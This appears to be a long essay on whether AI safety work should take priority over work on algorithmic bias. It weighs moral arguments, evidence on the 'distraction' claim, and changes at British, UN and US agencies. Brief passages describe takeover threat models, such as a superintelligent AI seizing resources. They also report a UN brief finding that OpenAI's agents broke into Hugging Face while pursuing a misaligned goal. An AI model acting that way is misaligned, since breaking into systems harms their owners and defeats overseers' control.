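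Arthur could instead consider the people who would actually die. If each citizen's risk were independent, he could expect the research to save about fifty people, and he should choose it over the patients. But the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone in the country or no one, so Arthur can be almost certain that choosing the patients will not cause anyone's death. Curran argues that a greater danger would not change this, because the citizens' claims depend on how much the research reduces the risk.

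Her argument is weaker against the official's cyberattack tests, because attacks on hospitals can happen many times a year in different places. A funder who made them rarer could expect to save somebody, even without knowing whom.

The argument may not favor the hiring audit either, because an audit also spreads small chances over many people. Suppose biased software lowers a woman's chance of an interview by two percentage points, and the audit has a one in ten chance of correcting this. The audit then gives her a one in 500 chance of gaining an interview. The break-even safety project in the earlier example would lower her chance of dying by one in 1.6 million. If she has forty years left to live, the audit is worth more to her only if missing an interview is worse than losing about four and a half days of life. An applicant who applies to fifty employers that use the same software has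 much more to gain.

Critics say that theories of this kind cannot handle risk at all. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of these theories' principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid almost everything, because ordinary activities put other people at risk. Driving, for example, is sure to kill somebody eventually, and that person's complaint is far more serious than anyone else's about having to walk.

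Contractualists can permit driving by comparing people's prospects in advance, since most people expect to gain from it. But this method has odd results in a case from Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine, which will injure one of them unless someone else disarms it. That person would catch pneumonia, but the worker's injury would be ten times as bad. Each worker faces only a 1% risk, so under this method the person who would catch pneumonia has the strongest complaint and may refuse to help. Rüger also rejects the method, partly because it favours victims we can identify over those we can't.

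Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes asking whether a victim's fate is already settled. In one of his cases, a government can stop a deadly comet only by releasing a hazard over Florida, where a man will lose his leg, or over California, where one of forty million people will die. If the hazard kills only the Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, that person has a full complaint against death, even though nobody knows who it is. But if a roulette wheel picks the victim at random, Steuwer would allow the government to choose California. Many people will think a life matters more than a leg in both cases.

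Lazar instead accepts the critics' view that small risks of the same harm should add up. Under that rule, sparing more than five million people a one-in-ten-million risk of death each can outweigh sparing one person a 50% risk, and Arthur could fund the research. When one harm is much worse than the other, Lazar thinks the answer depends on probability. People may drive to buy popcorn if the risk of killing somebody is tiny, but not if it is high.

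By Lazar's test, the answer may depend on how much of the work the official considers at once. Many lost interviews might outweigh a grant that lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 1.6 million, but they would be much less likely to outweigh a national programme that lowered it by one in a hundred, even if the programme consisted entirely of such grants. Curran admits that her reasoning would probably count against much work on natural disasters too. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both protect people like Jones and allow us to work on catastrophes.

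### Who sets the priorities

The people who decide how to spend money on AI safety seldom lose jobs or benefits to biased software. If a fair ranking of harms requires the people harmed to take part, a ranking made without them is unfair. It may also be inaccurate, because the people harmed know things that the decision-makers do not. Dutch parents, for example, complained for years before the authorities took them seriously.

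In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and planned an international summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023) replied in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about safety. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

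According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, a later workshop that Lazar helped to organise found that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups. The participants were less sure what role these groups should have. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) complains that the International AI Safety Report does not explain how its writers chose which risks to include. The report, which 96 experts wrote with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies, lists bias and loss of control together as malfunctions.

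Others object to classifying bias as a safety issue. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who calls this a "purposeful confusion of terms" that benefits people skilled at navigating bureaucracies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the opposite side and recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias, on its merits. That seems right, but the official still has to compare the two projects, and the definition of safety does not change how effective the audit would be.

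The best reply to the argument about representation is that the victims of a future catastrophe have no say either. Many of them are children or not yet born, and others live in countries with no influence over AI companies. People not yet born have an especially weak position in contractualism, because if humanity dies out, they will never exist to object. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. But people alive today would also die, and they can object on their own behalf.

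Better representation might not reverse the ranking. Someone who has lost a job to biased software may still care more about keeping the local hospital open. The official can find out only by asking such people, and should also ask those who depend on the hospital.

### Small harms that build up to a catastrophe

The discussion so far has treated bias and existential risk as separate problems. Hinton, for example, has said that concerns such as bias are not "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes this separation. She describes a decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to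 climate change, in which each emission does little damage but the total damage can be irreversible.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has spread propaganda, exposed household devices to hackers, expanded surveillance, destroyed jobs and violated people's rights. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

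If discrimination by AI helps to weaken societies in this way, fairness work reduces existential risk, and the calculation omits part of the value of that work. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give the build-up of social harms as much attention as the failure of a superintelligent system.

She acknowledges that past societies have collapsed without ending civilisation, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible, but the world recovered from the pandemic. She answers the objection that nobody could predict such a complicated process by saying that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor the process. She does not explain how to recognise a dangerous threshold or how to calculate the probability of collapse.

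Bias plays only a small part in her scenario. AI systems subject people to discriminatory profiling and deepen existing inequalities, but propaganda, economic disruption and cyberattacks cause most of the damage. She offers no evidence that bias in particular makes a society less able to recover.

Researchers could look for such evidence by comparing Dutch families flagged by the tax authority's model with similar families who scored just below the threshold. If the flagged families later trusted the government less and ignored more of its emergency warnings, that would support the first step. Researchers would also need to show that distrust spreads beyond the victims, that biased AI causes more of it than biased officials would, and that it slows a country's recovery from a shock such as a long blackout.

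The Dutch scandal is ambiguous evidence. It brought down a government, but the country could still expose a serious wrong and compensate the victims. Many societies have also practised severe discrimination for centuries without collapsing. To cause collapse, biased AI would have to add something new, perhaps by treating people unfairly on a larger scale or in ways they can't challenge.

If the evidence were found, the official could include it in the calculation. In the earlier example, a fairness project that also cut the risk of extinction by one part in 16,000 would do twice as much good as before. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also supports the cyberattack tests, because the collapse in her scenario begins with a cyberattack.

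### Defeating the ranking or limiting its use

A strict refusal to add up tiny risks would defeat the ranking of threat reduction above bias reduction where the threat is extinction, whatever the probabilities. A serious drawback is that it would also count against much work on floods and earthquakes. Evidence that bias makes societies fragile could also defeat the ranking, but nobody has yet produced any. Giving priority to the worse off can reverse the ranking only when the projects are already fairly close in value or the disadvantaged group is small.

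The objections about rights and representation work differently. An official can accept both and still spend the next grant on cyberattack tests, but they limit what the official may do in the name of safety. The official may not buy discriminatory benefits software to save money for more tests. Nor may a government exempt AI companies from equality law so that they can concentrate on security. If a security agency's software flagged people as likely hackers because of their nationality, the agency could not justify this by pointing to the attacks it had prevented. A public body that puts threats first must still hear from the people who face discrimination before it decides, and explain its decision to them afterwards.

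## Whether attention and money for one are taken from the other

According to premise 4, effort is limited, so work on one problem displaces work on the other. This is true of a single grant, because the official can't spend the same pound on both the cyberattack tests and the hiring audit. But fairness work doesn't necessarily shrink whenever safety work grows. Safety work may take money and attention from fairness work, but it may also take them from fields unrelated to AI, or attract so much interest in AI that fairness work grows too.

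Most people who call one concern a distraction from the other support fairness work, and say that warnings about extinction take attention from discrimination. Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that politicians who associate "AI safety" with campaigns against bias stop listening before anyone can mention the risk of losing control of AI.

Attention, money, skilled staff and political time are scarce in different ways. Someone who worries about biased hiring software can start worrying about cyberattacks without worrying less about the software. But a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and a researcher has only one career. Money is in between, because donors can fund both concerns by giving more in total or by giving less to causes unrelated to AI. The claim that one concern distracts from the other could therefore be true of parliaments even if it isn't true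 of the public.

Suppose a new donor gives £10 million to safety work. If fairness work receives £10 million less as a result, displacement is complete. If it receives £2 million less, displacement is one fifth. If the gift makes AI a more popular cause and fairness work receives more, there is no displacement. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what fairness work would have received without the gift. Its budget can rise even when displacement has occurred, because it might otherwise have risen faster.

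### Finite laws, funds and working hours

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, replied in *Noema* magazine that year, making the distraction claim in unusually full form. They wrote that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose. They argued that making extinction a global priority therefore takes laws, research and funding away from mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and other harms that researchers have already documented.

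They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, and one has caused a mass extinction before, yet governments spend little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and needs such as clean energy are more pressing. They also suggest that attention might be scarcer than money because people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject at a time.

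Some critics argue that even a government with time for both problems might write worse rules if it had superintelligence in mind. Limits on releasing AI models openly could help keep a dangerous system under control, but they could also strengthen monopolies and make models harder for outsiders to inspect. Having researchers describe on a form how their work might contribute to extinction could distract them from asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models reinforce social biases.

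These mechanisms are plausible, but Richards and colleagues offer no measurements of them. Even though resources are finite, those used for safety work need not come from work on bias. If a philanthropist funds research on superintelligence instead of malaria nets, the people who lose are those at risk of malaria rather than those who face biased software.

They object to giving priority to a rogue superintelligence, but their list of neglected problems includes cybersecurity and military misuse. Their argument therefore groups the cyberattack tests with the hiring audit, whereas the official has to choose between them. An official could agree with the whole article and still fund the tests. They also don't want all research on existential risk to stop, since they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, to be useful soon.

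### Whether companies gain from talk of superintelligence

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical-AI team, thinks claims of existential risk are overblown and believes the real issue is "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Democracy Now! interviewed her in October 2026 for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, after she had won a Right Livelihood Award for investigating the harms and hype around AI. She said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

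According to this charge, talk of AI's threats could weaken protection against bias even if the public cared about bias as much as ever. Suppose a hiring program rejects women because its makers tested it badly. A court can treat the program as an ordinary faulty product. But if legislators come to see AI as a superhuman force that only a few companies understand, they may set the ordinary law aside and ask those companies to help write a new one, and the discrimination would then go unpunished.

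Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument and answer it step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They are not neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In their reconstruction, the argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, turns discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it.

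They agree that investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. On executives, they point out that tobacco and energy companies gained influence over policy by playing down the dangers of their products. Technology companies had money and access long before extinction became a popular subject. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. They suggest that a company would be unlikely to do this if it wanted the public to dwell on AI's dangers.

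That last reply is weaker than the others. A company could welcome vague talk about godlike future systems and still want its employees to keep quiet about a specific fault in this year's product. Tobacco companies gained influence without exaggerating danger, but AI companies could still gain from exaggerating it. Gebru's charge is about what particular executives ask legislators for, so the way to test it is to examine their lobbying. If they warn of extinction in public and ask in private for exemptions from liability, she is right about them, whatever the true risk of extinction.

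The charge applies less well to safety researchers who oppose their employers. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that he had spent months urging Google to adopt stronger restrictions. Neither danger requires superintelligence, and Richards and colleagues list surveillance and military misuse among the pressing risks that talk of extinction might crowd out. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to rally eminent AI researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he afterwards called the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". His resignation shows that a safety researcher can care a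 great deal about other harms, though he complains that influential colleagues would not act on them.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best experimental evidence on the distraction claim concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

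Participants then judged existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they said whether AI could cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

The headlines about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should have made present harms seem less serious. The table shows how the headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, and a negative number would indicate distraction.

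| Question about present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It is the only result that could support the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the third experiment. We calculate from that experiment's figures that a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. However, the third experiment was not an exact repeat of the second. It had no British participants, and people rated every outcome on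 the list, whereas those in the second experiment rated only one of each kind.

People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The word "automatically" is a careful qualification, because her participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

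More importantly, people can raise their ratings of every concern at once, but a budget has to be divided between them. If a voter rates both bias and extinction nine out of ten, a finance minister still doesn't know how to divide £10 million. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

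Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, but their result may not hold in the other direction. A survey of 82 people provides a little evidence on both directions. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it. Those who answered questions about bias first were no less concerned about safety. A sample that small could detect only fairly large effects.

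Extinction may also attract too little attention to take any from other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. They want governments to do more about catastrophic risks, so a different result would have suited them better. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that the resulting demand for regulation would help to reduce the larger dangers too.

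If they are right, attention to present harms could help safety work, but those harms might not include bias. Trippenbach and colleagues mention AI bias alongside extinction as a subject that can seem abstract and remote from daily life. Stories about children and chatbots may take more newspaper space from fairness research than stories about superintelligence do. The test also measured reactions to messages, and people who say a message moves them do not always write to their representatives.

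### Searches, grants and laws after 2023

The spring of 2023 was a rough natural experiment. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety issued its statement. Public interest in existential risk rose sharply. If the supply of attention were fixed, interest in discrimination by AI should have fallen.

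Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches which found that interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" was higher after the surge than before it. Several prominent critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster than before. These increases could reflect general excitement about AI, so the analysis also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI as a whole. More searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more searches for "algorithmic bias", though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. They were also associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, but with slightly fewer for "AI ethics" and a larger drop in searches for "copyright".

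The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only common cause of both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For example, a television interview in which Buolamwini debated a safety researcher would have raised both. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a large distraction effect on the public.

Grants to fairness organisations also held up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the surge, and grants to two organisations don't show what happened across the field. Fairness work may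 have had a harder time since.

The main reason to doubt that donors move money from one field to the other is that the fields have largely had different donors. VentureBeat reports that the Center for AI Safety said it received over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which paid for much of the fairness work, were not choosing between the Center for AI Safety and the Algorithmic Justice League. Open Philanthropy might have been, but an effective altruist funder could just as easily have spent the money on global health. A government department or research council with a fixed budget for AI, however, has to take any extra money for security from its other AI work.

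The evidence for the distraction claim is mixed even in politics, where it should be strongest because legislative time is limited. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the same months members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers answered that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias. That division of labour may have been sensible, but it meant the ministers and executives there spent less time discussing discrimination.

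Swoboda and colleagues also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They take this as a sign that existential risk had not come to dominate politicians' attention. But legislators still spend time on hearings, amendments and votes for a bill that is later vetoed. To know whether the vetoed bill displaced anything, we would have to find a bill on discrimination that legislators dropped for lack of time.

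They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone concerned about present harms might want developers to work on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which someone concerned about extinction might consider useless. Overall, though, they judge the evidence for distraction to be poor, and at least one prominent fairness researcher, Narayanan, has come to agree. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought that neither individuals' opinions nor advocacy groups' influence on policy had gone as he feared. He also said that the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together.

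### Two separate literatures

That reluctance is clear in publication records, which people sometimes cite as a sign that the fields are rivals. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller linked 4,564 researchers, each with at least two papers, to their co-authors and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

Other figures from the same network make the division look less severe. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of these researchers had used keywords from both fields. Some of that overlap is superficial, since the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". They also counted the pairs of researchers linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships. These chains linked 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels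 "safety" and "ethics" made no difference. But they linked only 15% of pairs in which both researchers worked on ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two fields. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The division between safety and ethics therefore explains very little of the concentration, which arises almost entirely because a few prolific authors connect the whole network.

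For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers from both fields on how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model placed 95.4% of the papers in a category called "disengagement." Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without discussing how they conflict, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 were openly confrontational.

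Confrontation appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about 6). Some ethics papers argued that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that real systems often lack, and others that the focus on future threats hides present harm. With numbers this small, a few misclassified papers would change the comparison. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all the papers that the model first put in the rare categories and 100 of the others. They agreed only moderately until they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the check was not fully independent.

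They define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper that measures gender bias in CV screening and never mentions cyberattacks counts as disengaged, though its authors may have had no reason to mention them, since most papers in any field ignore most other fields.

Neither study measures competition. We can't infer from how often researchers in two fields write papers together whether one field takes money from the other. To find that out, we would look at budgets. Fields with no shared researchers may not compete at all if different donors fund them, while two halves of a university department may collaborate closely and still compete for a single post. If anything, a wide separation makes it less likely that safety work is drawing away established fairness researchers, since few people cross over.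 Safety work could still attract students who would otherwise have gone into fairness work, and co-authorship among published researchers would not reveal that.

### Where company staff went

Staffing decisions at technology companies are more direct evidence, and they mostly point to a third competitor for attention and money, the companies' own products. An early case is Gebru's departure from Google in 2020. According to TIME, she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models, though Google says she resigned. The dispute was over criticism of a technology Google was developing and did not involve safety research.

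Larger cuts began in November 2022, when Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in the mass lay-offs after Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products.

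Safety work does not seem to have been taking these people's places, since OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI did not prosper either. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, and dissolved it the following May, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint that fairness researchers at Meta could also have made. The pressure at both companies came from the race to release products, so a fairness team and a safety team under the same management may gain more from defending each other's budgets than from attacking them.

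A merger is harder to interpret. In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, which also employs many safety researchers. The move may have given the people who audited models for bias more influence by bringing them closer to the people who build the models, but it may also have put them under managers who cared more about other risks. An outsider could tell only by comparing what those teams worked on before and after the move, and companies rarely publish that.

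The two kinds of work compete most directly for staff when they need the same skills. An engineer who can send 40,000 test prompts to a language model and analyse the answers could help with either of the official's projects. Few engineers can do this, and AI companies pay them far more than a public body can. An official who can hire only one has to choose which project that person will work on, even if both fields are growing.

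## How public bodies have divided the work

Governments and international bodies have already had to choose between work on bias and work on threats. If premise 4 is right, their records should show money, staff or attention moving from one to the other. But a public body can also stop working on bias because someone else is better placed to deal with it, or because its political leaders dislike the subject. Work on bias may then shrink without work on threats gaining anything.

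### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute invited grant applications on such subjects, including whether AI might reinforce biases in transport and emergency services.

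In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected, though he cited no survey, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle did not claim that money was short or that work on bias had hindered the institute's other work.

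Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies AI's effects on society, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

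Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected for a different reason, in a statement that does not mention bias. She worried that the British institute's partnership with Ministry of Defence scientists might lead to superficial checks that cleared AI models for military use before they were ready. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and extract sensitive data used to train them. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government had just announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. If Khlaaf is right, giving up fairness work does not ensure that a body will do its security work well.

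It is hard to tell how much effort the change moved away from bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said its work "won't change". If they were right, few people can have moved from bias to cyberattacks, because few were working on bias. Meyer suggests a political motive. Britain seemed to be aligning itself with the Trump administration, which opposed diversity programmes, and that same week both governments had refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. Meyer also thought the institute had stopped focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control, but Kyle wrote that Britain must not ignore risks from the models themselves.

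### Who deals with bias in Britain

Kyle told the committee that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Both had begun before the change, so neither replaced what the institute had given up.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that opened in October 2023, offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce discrimination by AI. The government chose four winners in 2024, including one that worked on CV screening. The competition was useful, but the government had put £100 million, 250 times as much, into the taskforce that became the institute. The competition's work also ends when its projects do, even though developers keep releasing new models.

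AI assurance means checking that an AI system does what its makers claim. These checks include bias audits and tests of accuracy or security, so the government could increase its support for assurance without funding more bias audits.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has done more about hiring, though Kyle did not mention it. It audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. It had the legal powers and expertise for this work, so the official with one grant to spend might reasonably leave the hiring audit to it.

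But the regulator examined tools that were already on sale, while the AI Security Institute can test models before their release. A bias that the institute could have reported to the developer may now reach thousands of employers before anyone reports it. Testing for it would have taken little work. Vohra and Ravikiran needed about 40,000 short prompts to compare five models, whereas the institute and its partner spent five months building the network for the hardest cyberattack test. A body that already has access to the models could run a basic name audit with little effect on its security work, so premise 4 is a weak reason for dropping bias altogether. Auditing complete hiring systems would take more work.

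### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), devotes eight pages to bias and ten to loss of control. It finds that researchers have neglected discrimination against older and disabled people. In 2023, papers at a leading conference on fairness were twice as likely to address race and gender as age. The report also concludes that methods for reducing bias are unreliable and sometimes create new biases, and that developers have no clear way to tell when they have reduced bias enough.

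Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities, so it has no section on bias. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They say they left these out because evidence on emerging risks is especially uncertain, which makes careful analysis there especially valuable, and because a narrower report complements other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

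The argument from uncertainty is a reasonable version of the argument from marginal value. Governments can already read hundreds of studies of bias, but few good summaries of what is known about AI agents escaping control. But the evidence on bias is changing too. The 2025 edition cites studies in which AI models often favoured White women's names over Black women's names when screening CVs. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned slightly the other way or showed no clear gap. A government that relies on these reports will not learn this from the second edition.

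Britain's AI Security Institute, which provides the report's secretariat, dropped bias from its own scope a year before the report did. But the report's writers had full discretion over its content, and nothing suggests that the British government chose the new scope. Dobbe complained that the first edition did not explain its choice of risks. This complaint applies less to the second edition, which gives reasons for its choice.

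The division of labour depends on the UN panel doing its share. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the same month the second edition came out. It voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs, so he leads both bodies that are supposed to complement each other.

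The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published that July, covers bias briefly and not in its own section. The panel finds growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discrimination, which is illegal in most countries, and that the harm often falls on marginalised groups. The 2025 safety report gave governments much more detail, with eight pages on where bias comes from and how well each remedy works.

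The panel says more about language, and has taken up some of the work on bias there. Over 7,000 languages are in use, but developers train and test models on only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A system that translates medical advice well for English speakers but dangerously for Tigrinya speakers is biased in the sense used here, because it misjudges one group more than another.

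The panel's shorter briefs have not filled the remaining gap. The first, released in September, concerned loss of control. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's finding that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Responding quickly to such an incident made sense, but loss of control was a subject already reserved for the safety report. A later brief, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers helping countries build up their AI expertise and returns to the performance gaps between languages.

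The panel's list of possible future subjects includes child safety, the environment and the use of AI in courts. A brief on courts could cover risk scores like those from COMPAS, but the list does not include discrimination itself. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Until then, neither body offers governments a detailed assessment of bias more recent than the one from January 2025.

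### How the United States changed the meaning of bias

In the United States, fairness work and safety work lost official support together. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which covered both discrimination and the dangers of powerful models. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety.

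NIST, the federal standards agency, made the same change. Its AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, each of which signed a research agreement with the agency. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the members a new version of the agreement. In the old version, NIST had encouraged them to help find and correct models that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". One researcher, speaking anonymously, warned that discriminatory algorithms might now go unchecked.

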